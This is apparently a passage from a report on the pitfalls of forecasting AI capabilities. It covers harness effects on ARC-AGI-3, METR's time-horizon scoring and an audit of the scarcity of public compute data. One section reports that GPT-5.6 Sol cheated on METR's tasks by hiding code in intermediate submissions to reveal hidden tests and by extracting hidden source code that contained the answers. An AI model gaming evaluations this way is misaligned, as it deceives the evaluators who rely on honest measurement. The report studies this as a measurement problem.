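This supports forecasting general measures, but even a good forecast of the index can be a poor guide to a single test. Early in 2026, the fitted curves linked an ECI of 169 to a score of about 85% on FrontierMath's easier tiers. Astra, with an ECI of 167, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier. Even a perfect forecast of the index would have led to a FrontierMath forecast that was far too low, because the conversion from ECI to benchmark score relied on scores from the faulty version.

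### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for this purpose. These are some of the results for different amounts of reasoning:

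| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, switching Astra from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter added 3.7 logits, nearly two-thirds of what the best model gained in the Standard harness between March and September. Astra also scored higher in the Provider Adapter with no extra reasoning than in the Standard harness with the maximum. Runs in the Provider Adapter were cheaper at every effort level.

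ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies and now publishes both scores. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, still far above GPT-5.6 Sol.

The harness may also have contributed to the low scores in March. A trader on Manifold pointed to a blog post in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 80% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with a fairly simple custom harness. ARC Prize hasn't verified this, and the harness may work less well on the private games. But if the result is right, a model that scored almost nothing in the official test could already do most of the public games with better support, and the later jump came partly from models learning to do without it.

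The forecast "some model will reach 50% by the end of 2026" came true in both harnesses. The forecast that some model will match humans has not come true so far on the Standard harness, and on the Provider Adapter the result depends on whether 99.9% counts as matching 100%.

### When a model cheats

METR ran into a different measurement problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, because the model often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

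The estimated time horizon depends on what METR does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings. Even if time horizons double every 89 days, that gap represents over a year of progress. The choice of scoring rule therefore matters more than nearly any disagreement between forecasters about the year ahead.

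Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task without cheating, while counting it as success gives the model credit for finding a bug. Excluding those attempts removes all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. That judgment is sensible, but it can't be used to test the trend because it was partly based on the trend.

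Ten days earlier, Manifold's traders had given a 96% chance that METR's time horizon would exceed 20 hours in 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of 20 hours under the usual rule but easily exceeded it under either of the others.

Estimates of the time horizon also differ for reasons other than cheating. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours in February (akimakimov, 2026, *AGI Progress Journal*), then corrected it to about 12 hours in March.

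The same February update gave GPT-5.3 Codex a horizon of 6.5 hours, slightly less than GPT-5.2's 6.6, although GPT-5.3 Codex set a new record on the ECI. Whether a forecaster saw progress that month depended on which measure they had chosen.

### How much public data there is

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but audited the data instead. His collection covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, of which 27 are closed and 35 are open, meaning downloadable by anyone. He checked how many had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon, because predicting the horizon from compute requires both.

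Only seven systems in the sample had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. All 35 open systems had a compute estimate, but none had a horizon. METR had measured 26 of the 27 closed systems, but 19 of the 27 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. Collecting more systems of the same kinds wouldn't fix this, because the companies that build the models METR tests have mostly stopped publishing their compute.

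The measurements also come from few sources. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record, 52 (73%) come from METR's current time horizon program. These results share tasks and methods, so an error in METR's procedure could affect all of them. Costa calculates that the record is about as diverse as one drawn equally from 1.85 sources.

He also examined METR's switch to a newer set of tasks, using the seven models that had results on both sets. On a logarithmic scale, the newer horizons rose 1.206 times as fast as the older ones, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that rate, a model with eight times another's horizon on the older tasks would have about twelve times the other's horizon on the newer ones.

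This accounts for nearly all of the difference between METR's two doubling times since 2024. The older tasks gave 109 days, which becomes 90 when divided by 1.206, and the newer tasks gave 89. The newer set might still measure long horizons better, so this doesn't show that the older tasks were right.

Costa's second comparison used six models with scores on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with different questions and more answer options. In logits, a gain on MMLU corresponded to a nearly equal gain on MMLU-Pro (a slope of 0.976). In percentage points, the gain on MMLU-Pro was about 1.3 times as large (a slope of 1.312). A forecast that joins the two tests into one long trend will therefore depend on which scale it uses.

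Six or seven models are too few to settle such questions. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference in slope would take 23 to 31 models tested on both versions. Benchmark makers could provide this data by rerunning a fixed group of older models, both weak and strong, whenever they change a test.

The audit is a preprint by a single author, who selected the 62 systems partly because they had the records he needed. He also deliberately included METR's whole series, so the 73% describes his collection, not AI measurement in general. A researcher who had included Epoch AI's many benchmark results would have found a much smaller share for METR.

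Costa accepts that a forecast based on release dates can be useful even without compute data. He thinks forecasters should state the benchmark version, the harness and how much compute the model may use, and retest their method after the benchmark changes. He also points out that developers may have much fuller private records, so the gaps he found limit what outsiders can check more than what developers can predict about their own models.
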